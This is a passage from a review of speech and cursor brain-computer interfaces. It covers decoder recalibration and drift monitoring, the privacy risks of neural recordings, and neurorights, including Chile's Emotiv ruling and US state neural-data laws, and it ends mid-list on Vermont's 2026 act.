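Supervised recalibration, which uses text or targets given to the computer in advance, is the most dependable method, but the user has to stop to do a calibration exercise. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that T16's inner-speech decoder learned this way, adding each prompted sentence to its training data after decoding it. Because these exercises interrupt the user, researchers have looked for labels that require no extra effort from them.

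Fan and colleagues tested the most obvious source, the language model. Their participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. He copied sentences about once a month for 403 days by attempting to handwrite them. In each session he used a frozen decoder for one block of sentences and a self-updating decoder for two others.

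The self-updating decoder had no access to the prompts. After each sentence, the software spent about nine seconds retraining the network, treating the language models' final output as the correct text. The frozen decoder got 26.5% of words wrong and the self-updating one 6.2%. Ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. T5 noticed the difference and preferred the updated system.

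The team then ran several methods on the same recordings, from days 28 to 228. With no recalibration, 23.2% of words were wrong. Recalibrating with labels from the language model reduced this to 3.7%, and using the true text reduced it to 2.1%, so the language model's labels gave about 92% of the improvement that perfect labels would have given. The language model was essential, because the network got 19.2% of characters wrong when the researchers used its unassisted output as labels, compared with 4.8% for the full method.

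This makes self-updating seem to have almost no downside, but the remaining errors may not be spread evenly across words. In the earlier example, the recording favours "livid" by 3 to 2, but the language model rates "living" as more likely. The label becomes "living", and the update trains the network to associate that signal with the wrong sounds. After several repetitions, the 3 to 2 ratio may shrink to an even split and then reverse. Once it has reversed, turning down the language model no longer brings "livid" back, because the updates have carried the language model's error into the network, which now favours the more common word too.

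Nobody appears to have measured how fast this happens. Fan and colleagues retrained the network on labels made by altering random letters in the correct text, and found that its error rose almost in step with the labels' error. But a language model's mistakes are biased towards common words, so an average over ordinary English sentences could hide the gradual loss of a user's rarer words. T15's system is safer in this respect because he must approve a sentence from conversation before it becomes a label.

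Software can use clicks to label the data that updates a cursor decoder. If the user clicks "Send", the software can assume that she was aiming for that button and label the previous few seconds as movement towards it. An accidental click then mislabels the whole path. A copilot that pulls the cursor towards its best guess would create a worse problem, because the next update would use that guess as evidence of her intent.

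T15's cursor decoder avoids this by learning only during calibration, when the target is known. With the linear decoder, he spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day on calibration. A neural network that Card and colleagues trained on up to 44 earlier sessions cut this to 9.2 minutes. They don't update that network during use, and refresh only the scaling of its inputs and the separate click decoder. The result is encouraging for fixed decoders, but it covers less than a month, from the network's installation on day 654 to the end of the data on day 678.

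### Aligning one day's activity with another's

Alignment needs no labels. It relies on the idea that the activity of many neurons follows a smaller number of shared patterns, and that these patterns persist even when individual electrodes change. The software summarises a reference day in a table *Z*, which lists how strongly each electrode takes part in each pattern, and makes the same table for today. It then looks for the rotation *Q* that brings the two closest together:

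$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Z_{\text{ref}} - Z_{\text{today}}\,Q \rVert^2$$

If the match is good, the old decoder can read today's activity after the rotation, without anyone needing to know what the user was trying to do.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports that this approach restored cursor control in monkeys after the recordings changed. It didn't help T5. On the recordings from days 28 to 228, a well-known version of the method got 23.0% of words wrong, compared with 23.2% without recalibration. Fan and colleagues suggest that handwriting is harder to align because it involves more independent patterns than moving a cursor.

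When Fan and colleagues froze the shared part of the network and let only the day's input layer learn, the network got 7.0% of characters wrong, compared with 4.8% when all of it could learn. A fairly simple transformation of the input was therefore enough to undo most of the drift. The difficulty seems to be finding that transformation without labels. They tested only one alignment method in one participant, and they point out that others remain to be tried on handwriting.

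| Method | Participant and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and user-confirmed sentences | T15, nearly two years | Under 1% of words wrong with sound, 3.5% silently, on prompted sentences |
| Language-model labels, live | T5, 403 days | 6.2% of words wrong |
| Language-model labels, on recordings | T5, days 28 to 228 | 3.7% of words wrong |
| True text, on recordings | T5, days 28 to 228 | 2.1% of words wrong |
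| Alignment, on recordings | T5, days 28 to 228 | 23.0% of words wrong |
| Known cursor targets | T15, about ten months | 9 to 17 minutes of calibration a day |

The rows for T5's recordings can be compared directly with each other but not with T15's, because T15 used speech and had more electrodes and a newer decoder. Still, his 2026 results show that, with some help from the user, a decoder can stay accurate for longer than Fan and colleagues had tested.

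### Two learners with different costs

So far the user has been a source of signals to track. But users also learn, and a decoder that changes while its user learns creates co-adaptation. Madduri models the two as players in a game who share a task but have different costs. In the simplest version, the target is at a distance of 1, the user produces a signal of strength *E* and the decoder multiplies it by *D*, so the cursor reaches *DE*. The costs are

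$$c_{\text{user}} = (1-DE)^2 + \lambda_u E^2, \qquad c_{\text{decoder}} = (1-DE)^2 + \lambda_d D^2$$

Both include the same squared miss. The user also pays for effort, and the decoder pays a penalty for large weights. The λs set how much these extra costs count. The pair settles when neither can reduce its own cost by changing alone, which happens when

$$DE = 1-\sqrt{\lambda_u\lambda_d}, \qquad \frac{E}{D} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_d}{\lambda_u}}$$

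Suppose both λs are 0.01. Then *E* and *D* are both about 0.995, and the cursor covers 99% of the distance. If an engineer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.04, *D* falls to 0.7, *E* rises to 1.4 and the cursor covers 98% of the distance. The score hardly changes, but the user has to produce a signal that is 41% stronger. If she tires sooner, the cause won't be visible in the cursor data.

Learning speed also matters. When both penalties are 0.5, Madduri's equations imply that each update multiplies a learner's distance from the settled point by 1 − 2α, where α is its learning rate. At α = 0.4, a fifth of the distance remains after one update. At α = 0.9, the learner overshoots and ends up 80% as far away on the other side. When α is above 1, each update moves the learner farther from the settled point.

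The results of Madduri's forearm-muscle experiment broadly agreed with the model. A higher decoder penalty raised estimated effort but left tracking about the same. When the decoder updated quickly rather than slowly, participants followed the target less well and their estimated strategies changed less during the five-minute trials. A low penalty also made the cursor move faster on average, which did not show up in the tracking error. With the low penalty, some participants relaxed and kept the same speed, some kept up their effort and went faster, and others did a bit of both.

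Waggoner's objection, that a changing decoder can make a fixed user appear to adapt, applies to the estimates of effort and strategy. It doesn't affect the tracking errors or cursor speeds, which come straight from the recordings. Waggoner also recommends longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often, to separate brief adjustments from lasting ones. That would make the results more relevant to implants, since a few minutes of muscle control may be weak evidence about years of brain control.

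A decoder's designer can sometimes have more influence than this. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, 2023) reports that one algorithm steered people to the outcome that was best for the machine, even though they responded optimally to the costs they perceived. A BCI user's sense that she is doing as well as she can would therefore be weak evidence that the decoder has settled on something good for her.

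Theorists disagree about whether the decoder needs to adapt. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that with the right fixed decoder, the user's learning alone is enough to reach the best performance. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder under what it calls mild assumptions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first depends on choosing the right decoder in advance. Engineers can rarely do that, and the right choice may change within months if the signals drift.

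Experience with implants suggests changing the decoder sparingly. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional updates let the user develop much the same skill as with a fixed decoder, even when the signals drift gradually. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* cites a person with surface electrodes who gained stable control through sustained adaptation by both the person and the decoder.

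This applies mainly to cursors and robot arms, where the user learns from every movement. Speech users get less continuous feedback, so a speech decoder can probably change more often without undoing what its user has learned.

### Telling harmful drift from helpful updates

The validation step in T15's system compares a new version of the decoder with the current one on recent sentences. A long series of small changes can pass this test because each looks like an improvement, even though together they make the decoder worse. To detect this, researchers need a reference that doesn't change with the decoder.

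A frozen copy can serve as one. Fan and colleagues used theirs to show the benefit of updating, but the same comparison can reveal harm:

- If the frozen copy gets worse and the current decoder doesn't, the signals have changed and the updates are keeping up. This is what happened with T5.
- If both get worse, electrodes may be failing, or the user's way of speaking may have changed too much for the updates to follow.
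- If the current decoder falls behind the frozen copy, an update or a software release has probably done harm.

For speech, the frozen copy can process the same recordings in the background without bothering the user. A cursor decoder has to be tested live, because the user's signals include corrections for the mistakes of whichever decoder is running. The frozen copy also becomes less accurate over time. After a year, T5's frozen copy was so inaccurate that even a badly damaged update could have been more accurate, so it would make sense to keep a copy from the previous month as well as one from the first day.

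The comparison also requires knowing which sentences the user intended. Using sentences she has confirmed biases the comparison towards the current decoder, because that decoder produced them. Prompted sentences avoid this bias if the software never trains on them.

Testing a decoder with more prompts makes a fall in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose word accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, and errors are independent. A test of ten ten-word sentences would average one error before the fall and three after it. An alarm set at three errors would miss the fall about 42% of the time and go off falsely in 8% of tests. A test of 50 such sentences would average 5 errors before the fall and 15 after it. An alarm set at ten errors would then miss the fall about 7% of the time and go off falsely in 3% of tests. Real errors cluster on days when the user is tired, so a bad result should lead to a second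 test before anyone changes the decoder.

A test that uses only standard sentences could still miss the loss of "livid", so it should include words that matter to this user, such as names, technical terms from her job, and pairs like "can" and "can't".

Recording correction rates takes no extra effort from the user, but the rates are hard to interpret. If a user corrects 13% of her sentences in March and 8% in June, the decoder may have improved or she may have stopped bothering to fix its errors. Nagarajan suggests also recording how long corrections take and how often users override the system. If corrections fall while results on prompted sentences stay steady, that would suggest the user's habits have changed, and someone should ask her about it.

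When a test finds harm, the team can roll the decoder back to an earlier version. For a speech network, the engineers could restore the older shared part and fit a new input layer with a few sentences from the current day. They would also have to remove or relabel any sentences that the harmful version labelled wrongly. Card and colleagues train each new speech decoder on all usable labelled recordings, so a batch of sentences with "living" in place of "livid" would otherwise return at the next full training. To find those sentences, the team needs to know which version of the decoder produced each label.

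Rolling back a cursor decoder is harder. A user who has spent three months getting used to one version may at first do worse with the older one, even if it was better when she last used it. She may need some practice before the two can be compared fairly.

### The burden of testing and the cost of a fixed decoder

This checking takes time and energy from people who have little to spare. T15 speaks silently at about 50 words a minute, so fifty ten-word sentences would take him ten minutes, plus pauses. Done once a week, this adds little to the 66 hours or so that he uses the system. But for someone with advanced ALS, the checking is more of a burden than its length suggests. Card and colleagues varied their prompted tests between 50 and 200 sentences, depending partly on how much energy he had.

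Reserving some of the daily prompts for testing could avoid most of the extra work. If a user already reads ten sentences each morning, the software could train on three and test on seven, which gives 49 test sentences a week. Recalibration would be slower on days when the signals have changed a lot, so on those days the software could train on all ten and postpone the test.

Leaving the decoder fixed would avoid the risk of harmful updates, but T5's results show that it can lead to many more errors. With 26.5% of words wrong, a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct about 5% of the time if errors were independent, compared with 53% of the time with 6.2% wrong. For a handwriting decoder like his, the known harm of not updating is far greater than the suspected harm of learning from a language model's mistakes.

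One compromise is to let the day's input layer update freely but keep the shared network fixed until a new version has passed a prompted test. In T5's recordings, that restriction would have raised the character error rate from 4.8% to 7.0%. It would also limit how far the decoder could shift towards the language model's biases between tests, although the input layer can still learn some wrong labels. Someone who mostly chats with family might prefer the more accurate, freely updating version, while a user who relies on the device to refuse treatment has more reason to accept the extra errors, provided she can see and correct them.

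## Neural data privacy: what recordings reveal and who holds them

Most remedies for drift depend on keeping old recordings. But the recordings that keep T15's decoder accurate may also reveal things about him unrelated to decoding his speech.

Sankaran and Chiong distinguish the data security of such records, meaning who creates, keeps and shares the data, from mental privacy, meaning what the data disclose about a person's mind. They compare speech BCIs to the Kodak, the first affordable portable camera. The photographer, not the person photographed, decided who would see a picture, and the picture showed faces in more detail than other technologies of the time. Sankaran and Chiong argue that the security risks of speech BCIs are mostly familiar from other digital devices, but that the content of the data may be very different from what those devices collect.

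Either kind of protection can fail while the other works. A laboratory may keep a participant's recordings secure and still learn from them that his memory is failing, which he may not want anyone to know. A thief may steal recordings that nobody can interpret today, but someone with a better model could interpret them in ten years.

### Four kinds of data from one sentence

T15 has let the researchers publish a few of his sentences, including "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". A sentence like this can give rise to four kinds of data:

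- Raw signals are the voltages at his 256 electrodes. They expose the most, because any later method of analysis can start from them.
- Features, such as spike counts, leave out the full waveform but can still identify a person. In some systems a neural network learns which features to compute, and researchers call the resulting list of numbers an embedding.
- Decoded output is the sentence itself, which anyone can read without special equipment.
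- Later inferences are conclusions that someone draws from the other three, for example that he tires earlier in the day than he did last year. He may never see them, so he can't correct them.

On an average day of use, T15 produced about 4,400 words in 8.6 hours. The neural features for those hours amount to about 790 million numbers. Much of that is noise, but the data could still contain a lot of information that he didn't choose to express.

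### Identity, health and mental state

Recognising a person can take very little data. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, used scalp recordings from 36 people who rested or did mental arithmetic. They reduced each stretch of signal to 17 numbers, such as the power in each frequency band. A classifier used these numbers to tell rest from arithmetic with 78.8% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Other classifiers used the same numbers to identify the person with 69.2% accuracy (guessing would give 2.8%), gender with 85.8% accuracy, and one of three age groups with 78.9% accuracy.

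The result for age is less certain than the result for identity. In another experiment, which divided the data differently, accuracy was 71.8% for identity but 32.2% for age, no better than guessing. The classifiers in the first experiment may have recognised people whose ages they had already learned. That would still be a risk for anyone in the dataset, but it wouldn't show that classifiers can infer a stranger's age from 17 numbers.

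Removing the name from a recording is therefore weak protection. Bindra's classifier also recognised people in a later session, about half the time in a group of 15. But an attacker needs a named recording of the same person for comparison, as with a fingerprint. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) audited the embeddings from three EEG foundation models. These are large networks trained on many people's recordings, and other software uses the embeddings they produce. Tai found no sign that the raw waveform could be recovered from the embeddings, and an attacker could use them to identify only people in the attacker's reference set. The embeddings did reveal how the signal's power varied across frequencies. Gomasta and colleagues used this kind of information to recognise people, although it isn't a diagnosis.

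Brain recordings can also reveal information about a person's health. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe BrainLM, a model trained on 6,700 hours of functional MRI (fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain) and able to predict age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. A prediction that works on average can be wrong for many individuals, but an insurer might use it anyway. Cheap consumer headsets give only rough estimates of temporary states such as stress or focus, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

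Ienca suggests that a speech implant could supply markers of disease progression, response to medication or cognitive decline. T15's data already contain some hints of his condition, such as the link between his accuracy and fatigue. Even the log of when he used the system could be revealing, and Card and colleagues note that he may have skipped days for "a variety of private reasons".

### Words and images without surgery

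Decoding language from outside the skull takes far more cooperation. The most accurate non-invasive text decoders use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with a large helmet-like scanner. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 healthy volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised, and a decoder called Brain2Qwerty reconstructed the text from their brain activity. It got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

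For the second version of the decoder, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for 10 hours each (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). It got 39% of words wrong on average, but for the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the system learns from typing, which its intended users can't do. The system is also poorly suited to surveillance, because it requires ten hours of typing in a scanner, which few people would do without knowing why.

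*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) came closer to decoding private mental content. Six people spent about 17 hours each in an fMRI scanner, watching short videos and later recalling some of them with their eyes closed. A decoder trained only on scans from the viewing sessions generated descriptions of what they recalled. For the people whose recall was decoded best, the description matched the right video out of 100 candidates nearly 40% of the time. Participants had practised, a written cue told them which video to recall, and they were trying to picture it. While they were still reading the cue and preparing, results for most of them were close to chance.

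Some apparent progress in decoding speech came from a flaw in the method. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) re-examines an influential decoder of words that people hear. The decoder processes a whole sentence at once, using three seconds of recording from the start of each word. Most words are much shorter than that, so neighbouring recordings overlap, and the amount of overlap reveals how long each word lasted. The decoder can then guess a short word like "the" from timing alone. With 50 common words, it was right 22.3% of the time on real MEG recordings and 22.0% of the time on a synthetic signal that contained no brain activity.

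When the researchers decoded each word separately, accuracy on real recordings fell to 9.5%. When they combined five recordings of each word with a language model, they got 36.6% of words wrong with a 92-word vocabulary. The participant had listened to about 80 hours of speech in the scanner, and the decoder knew when each word began. Inner speech is even harder to decode. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025), a thesis, reports that it was mostly undecodable with either EEG or MEG.

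Decoders have needed people's cooperation, which has been a practical safeguard for privacy. *Dynadiff* (2025) cites evidence that decoding gets worse when people do something disruptive, such as counting backwards. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, notes that an earlier fMRI language decoder failed when its training data came from other people.

That second safeguard is getting weaker. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, reports that researchers at the University of Texas cut the training time for a new user of their fMRI decoder from 16 hours to one. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *MEG-XL*, pretrained a model on other people's recordings and matched earlier results with, for example, one hour of a person's own data instead of 50. However, their paper on timing lists one of their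 own 2026 papers, apparently this one, among those that built on the flawed method, so part of that gain may not come from brain signals.

These safeguards protect someone with an implant much less. T15, for example, has already supplied hundreds of hours of speech and wears the sensor for most of the day. The safeguards also don't prevent inferences about identity, which in the arithmetic study required the 36 participants only to rest or do sums.

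A wrong result can also harm someone. *Seeing Without Seeing* points out that if a decoder describes an image a person supposedly had in mind, the person has no outside record to contest it with. Horikawa accepts that such descriptions also reflect the language models and training material behind them. Ienca adds that decoding can be harmful even though it takes interpretation, because reading someone's diary also takes interpretation and is still a violation.

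### T15's recordings and privacy mode

T15's decoder runs on four computers on a cart in his home, so his speech doesn't have to pass through a company's servers. The software saves data from every session, which the researchers use to train later decoders. They don't share the neural data or transcripts from his independent use, apart from a few sentences published with his permission.

He can make an exception with privacy mode, which he can turn on or off at any time. When it is on, a red border appears around the screen, and the system works as usual but saves neither neural features nor decoded sentences.

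His decoder can't learn later from what he says in privacy mode. If he uses it whenever he talks to his doctor, the names of his drugs and symptoms never enter the training data, so the decoder may stay worse at the words he most wants to keep private. The loss is probably small for ordinary words, because the decoder learns their sounds from his other conversations. It could matter more if he discusses some things only in privacy mode, or if he spends a whole day in it while his signals drift.

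Developers could ease this trade-off by letting the software update the decoder at home with a private sentence and then delete the recording. Some trace of the sentence might remain in the decoder's weights, and any improvement from it would be lost at the next full retraining, which starts from stored recordings. A button that deletes the last ten minutes of recording would also help, because conversations often become private unexpectedly.

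Privacy mode is a data-security measure. The computer still decodes everything T15 tries to say, and other people in the room can still read the screen. Privacy mode also does not affect sentences he has already let the system save.

Those recordings may outlast his part in the trial. If he left and asked the laboratory to delete them, the decoders trained on them would still exist. A test of whether a particular recording had been in the training data scored between 0.50 and 0.70 with Tai's embeddings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so models sometimes retain a little information about individual examples. Copies held by others are a bigger problem, because nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. *BrainWhisperer* (2026) describes a public contest, Brain-to-Text '25, in which 466 teams worked on recordings from 256 electrodes.

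Consent is also harder to define when the uses of neural data change. *Seeing Without Seeing* proposes that consent forms state whether researchers may apply models trained on what people saw to what they imagine. Consent forms for speech trials could likewise state whether researchers may apply models trained on attempted speech to inner speech. Lavazza's wider concern is that a capacity developed to help patients may later serve other purposes, whatever the original researchers intended.

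### What each protection fails to stop

The most direct technical remedy is to remove private information before data leave the device. Gomasta and colleagues did this with adversarial training. An encoder turns the 17 numbers into a new list, *z*. One network uses *z* to do the intended task, while others, the adversaries, try to infer identity, gender and age from it. With identity alone, the encoder minimises

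$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

where each *L* is a network's error and λ sets how much privacy counts. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly. The adversary meanwhile keeps learning to do better, so the encoder can't succeed with a trick that fools it only once.

The researchers then attacked *z* with classifiers that had played no part in the training. Identification accuracy fell from 69.2% to 20.6%, which is still about seven times the chance level, while accuracy on the intended task fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. The encoder is also trained to hide only what its designers list, so if they don't list depression, nothing in the training discourages *z* from revealing it.

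Simpler methods reduced identification less. In the experiment with the other data split, adding random noise reduced it from 71.8% to 59.4%, and blanking the eight most revealing features reduced it to 51.8%. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) describes a defence that works on one mathematical summary of the signal, and reports that attackers who analyse the signal in another form can still identify many people.

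Other protections limit where data go or change how models learn. In federated training, each device trains on its own recordings and sends back only changes to the model. Differentially private training adds noise to reduce each example's influence on the result. Tai found that this method left the leak from the embeddings almost unchanged, which is unsurprising because Tai used it to train a classifier on top of a fixed encoder.

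| Protection | What it helps to prevent | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on a local computer | Sending signals to a company's servers | Storage on that computer, and later copying |
| Encryption | Reading by people without the key | Inferences by whoever holds the key |
| Deletion | New analyses of that copy | Use of other copies and of models already trained |
| Federated training | Pooling everyone's recordings in one place | Inferences from features that a device sends out in use |
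| Noise or feature removal | Some identification | Attacks that use the remaining information |
| Adversarial removal | Much of the leakage its designers listed | Remaining traces, and traits nobody listed |
| Differentially private training | Tracing individual training examples | Inferences from a fixed encoder's embeddings |

Combining these protections makes sense because they fail in different ways. *BrainWhisperer* presents a decoder small enough to run locally, which would keep a user's signals off the cloud. But T15's system already decodes locally and still saves nearly everything, so a buyer considering an "on-device" system should also ask what it stores.

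Implants also need protection against tampering. Besides violating a user's privacy by reading her recordings, an attacker could change what she appears to say by altering a speech decoder, or affect her brain directly by altering a stimulator's settings. Attackers would likely get in much as they would with other connected medical devices, through the wireless link, the computer that runs the software or the update channel. The wireless system that T15 hopes for would be more convenient than his cables but would add a radio link to defend. Security measures must also allow for emergencies, when a doctor may need quick access to a stimulator.

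An attacker may not have to break into a headset, because a game with permission to read its signal could, in principle, collect more data than it needs to run. Gomasta and colleagues cite early research that used consumer EEG devices to infer sensitive information from people's brain responses.

### Medical implants and consumer headsets

Implants give the richest data but usually come with the most supervision. Participant T15 gave written consent, and ethics boards at two institutions approved his trial. Chiurco, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *The marriage of neurotechnologies and AI*, contrast this with consumer devices, which can operate without institutional oversight or professional supervision. They warn that companies may share brain data with third parties, sell it to marketers or use it in ways they didn't disclose to customers.

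An audit of privacy policies can show what companies allow themselves to do, but not how often they do it. Finding out what they actually keep would require access to their servers. In their policies, companies should at least state separately whether they store raw signals or only scores such as "focus", whether they train models on this data, who else receives it, and whether deleting an account deletes the recordings.

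These questions also matter for headsets, even though their signal is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands sold for sleep, FRENZ and Elemind, that monitor EEG and play sounds in response. A device like this could collect hours of data every night from people who think of it as a sleep aid. Seventeen numbers were enough to recognise most people in a group of 36, though recognising one customer among a million would be much harder.

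The contrast may also fade as implants become products. T15's protections come largely from the research trial, and a company selling a similar device would collect the same rich signal but have different incentives. Sankaran and Chiong note that relatively few people have severe speech disorders, which leads some critics to suspect that investors are really interested in surveillance. That suspicion gives companies a reason to put limits on data use in the contract before surgery, when a patient can still decline.

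### Do neural data deserve special treatment?

Some ethicists and lawyers argue that existing ideas of privacy don't fit the brain, a position that Chiurco and colleagues call neuroexceptionalism. One argument is that people can choose what to type but not what their neurons do. Ienca describes brain data as unusually rich, collected over long periods and generated involuntarily. Sankaran and Chiong add that speech carries far more information per second than earlier biosensors could pick up, and that people think of language as close to thought. Because users can't check how a model interprets their signals, Bhattacharjee and colleagues would give the models' operators duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, like a doctor's or lawyer's.

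One reply is that other data already reveal as much as neural recordings do. A health record states that T15 has ALS, and his emails reveal more about his opinions than anyone could extract from his motor cortex. Chiurco and colleagues themselves report that reaction times on a tablet can give early signs of cognitive decline. Heart rate is also involuntary, as is much of what a phone records about sleep and movement. Ienca, who takes mental privacy very seriously, accepts that inferring traits from brain data raises the same kind of worry as genetic or behavioural data, but he thinks the richness of brain data makes the worry more serious.

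The reply works well for traits and illnesses. If an employer rejects an applicant because software predicts dementia, the harm is the same whether the prediction came from a headset or a tablet. A rule that covered only neural data would protect the applicant only if the prediction came from the headset. It might also miss wristbands, which can detect intended movements from muscle signals in the forearm without recording from the brain.

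Treating neural data like other personal data works less well when it reveals the content of a person's thoughts. An email contains what its writer chose to include, whereas a recording from an inner-speech device could contain a sentence the user had decided not to say. No phone or health record routinely captures that. Ienca argues that this sort of access is wrong largely regardless of how the information is later used. Current non-invasive devices can't capture such thoughts without a great deal of help from the person, so the case for special treatment is much stronger for implant users than for headset users.

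## Neurorights: proposed rights, enacted laws and their critics

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights meant to protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology. Privacy is the best known, but the proposals also cover identity, choice and freedom from unwanted changes to the mind. Much of the debate goes back to two papers from 2017.

### Two lists from 2017

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights:

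- Cognitive liberty is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Other writers include a right to use it on oneself, but Ienca and Andorno limit their argument to refusal.
- Mental privacy protects information in a person's mind from unauthorised collection, storage, use or deletion. It covers the brain activity itself as well as recordings of it, including activity the person can't control.
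- Mental integrity protects people from harmful interference with their brains. A violation has to meet three conditions: someone directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, the person has not given informed consent, and physical or psychological harm results.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity, and the coherence of their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, from changes that others make without consent. It doesn't require harm. If someone secretly reprogrammed a brain stimulator to make its user prefer a certain brand, that would violate this right even if she felt perfectly well.

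*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), written on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers, lists four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. It uses the word "neurorights" for the protection of identity (bodily and mental integrity) and agency (the ability to choose one's actions). It also calls for a right to keep one's neural data private. Its proposals on augmentation and bias are mostly policies rather than rights, such as limits on military use and a role for likely users in designing devices.

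Ienca and Andorno's list has no exact counterpart to agency, though agency is the concern closest to the problems of shared control. Yuste and Goering imagine a paralysed man who is annoyed with his research team when his robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he says must be a malfunction, but wonders whether his annoyance contributed. They also warn that "auto-complete" functions in a BCI could lead people to act in ways they struggle to claim as their own.

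The two papers also differ on enforcement. Yuste and Goering note that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights isn't legally binding, so they propose an international convention that would define prohibited acts, with a United Nations group to review compliance. They would keep neural data unshared by default and regulate its sale much as many countries regulate organ sales. Ienca and Andorno say more about the limits of each right, such as whether a court could ever order a brain scan.

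### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law specially protect brain activity and "the information derived from it" (Stanford Law School, *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*).

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to initiate the amendment, then brought a case against Emotiv, a US company that sells an EEG headset called Insight. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, reports that Girardi had accepted the company's terms, which was required for full use of the headset. Because he had no paid account, he couldn't export his recordings from Emotiv's cloud. He also objected that the company kept brain data for research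 even after a user closed an account, and argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and uses he hadn't agreed to.

Emotiv replied that he had given explicit consent and could withdraw it. The company said its research data were anonymous and so fell outside Chile's data-protection law. But the health authority reported that the headset was on sale without all the relevant authorisations, and the customs service found no record of a required certificate.

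In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi, Context reports. The judges held that storing and commercialising his brain data had violated his physical and mental integrity as well as his privacy. They ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about his use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device's sale and use complied with the law.

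The health authority concluded in 2024 that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. The ruling also left unclear what rules apply to scores or profiles that software derives from a recording. A bill with detailed rules has passed the Senate, but a committee of the Chamber of Deputies was still hearing experts on it in April 2026.

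Commentators disagree about how much the amendment contributed to the result. Some argue that ordinary privacy and data-protection law could have supported much of that result. Stanford Law School accepts that this may be true of the deletion order, but replies that only the amendment gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status.

### Neural data laws in four US states

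US states began with consumer privacy instead of constitutional rights. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut each added neural data to an existing privacy law. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) compares the four laws. In the table, the central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

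| State and start date | What the definition covers | Who has to comply | Main limits and exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral activity that a device can process | Businesses and nonprofits with data on more than 100,000 people a year, or that profit from selling data on at least 25,000 | Applies only to data used, or meant to be used, for identification |
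| California, January 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral activity | For-profit businesses with revenue above $25 million, that trade data on 100,000 residents or households, or that earn half their revenue from selling data | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data; extra protection only when a business infers characteristics |
| Montana, October 2025 | Data captured by neurotechnology, or measurements of central or peripheral activity | Organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data | Excludes physical effects such as movement and breathing rate; exempts government agencies, bodies under the federal health privacy law and some researchers |
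| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of central activity only | Businesses with data on 35,000 people, and any that control sensitive data or offer personal data for sale | Excludes peripheral activity |

Colorado requires companies to get a person's consent before processing their neural data, and to delete or permanently anonymise the data if the person withdraws consent. Connecticut also requires consent, unless the processing is reasonably necessary for its intended purpose, and requires separate consent before any sale. California has no general consent rule for neural data, but lets people limit how a business uses them. Montana requires separate consent for several kinds of disclosure and gives people access to their data.

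A company with 30 users of its speech implant would fall below both of Colorado's thresholds. California's law would probably apply only if the company's revenue were high enough. Montana's law would apply only if the company also handled genetic data. Victory (2025) suggests in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that lawmakers may have carried over this odd condition by accident from the older genetic privacy law. Connecticut's law is the most likely to apply, because it has no minimum number of customers for a company that controls sensitive data. The companies with the most revealing recordings could therefore escape most of these laws while they are small, although health privacy and research rules may apply to them.

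Victory also doubts that Colorado's law covers much, since companies don't currently use neural data to identify people. Classifiers can recognise people from EEG, but the law applies only if a company uses the data for identification or intends to.

### Newer laws, a federal bill and a global recommendation

Vermont has gone beyond data privacy. On May 18, 2026, its governor signed the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which recognises six rights:

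1. privacy of mental and neural data
2. freedom of thought
3. nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnology
4. the right to change one's decision about neurotechnology, and to choose how
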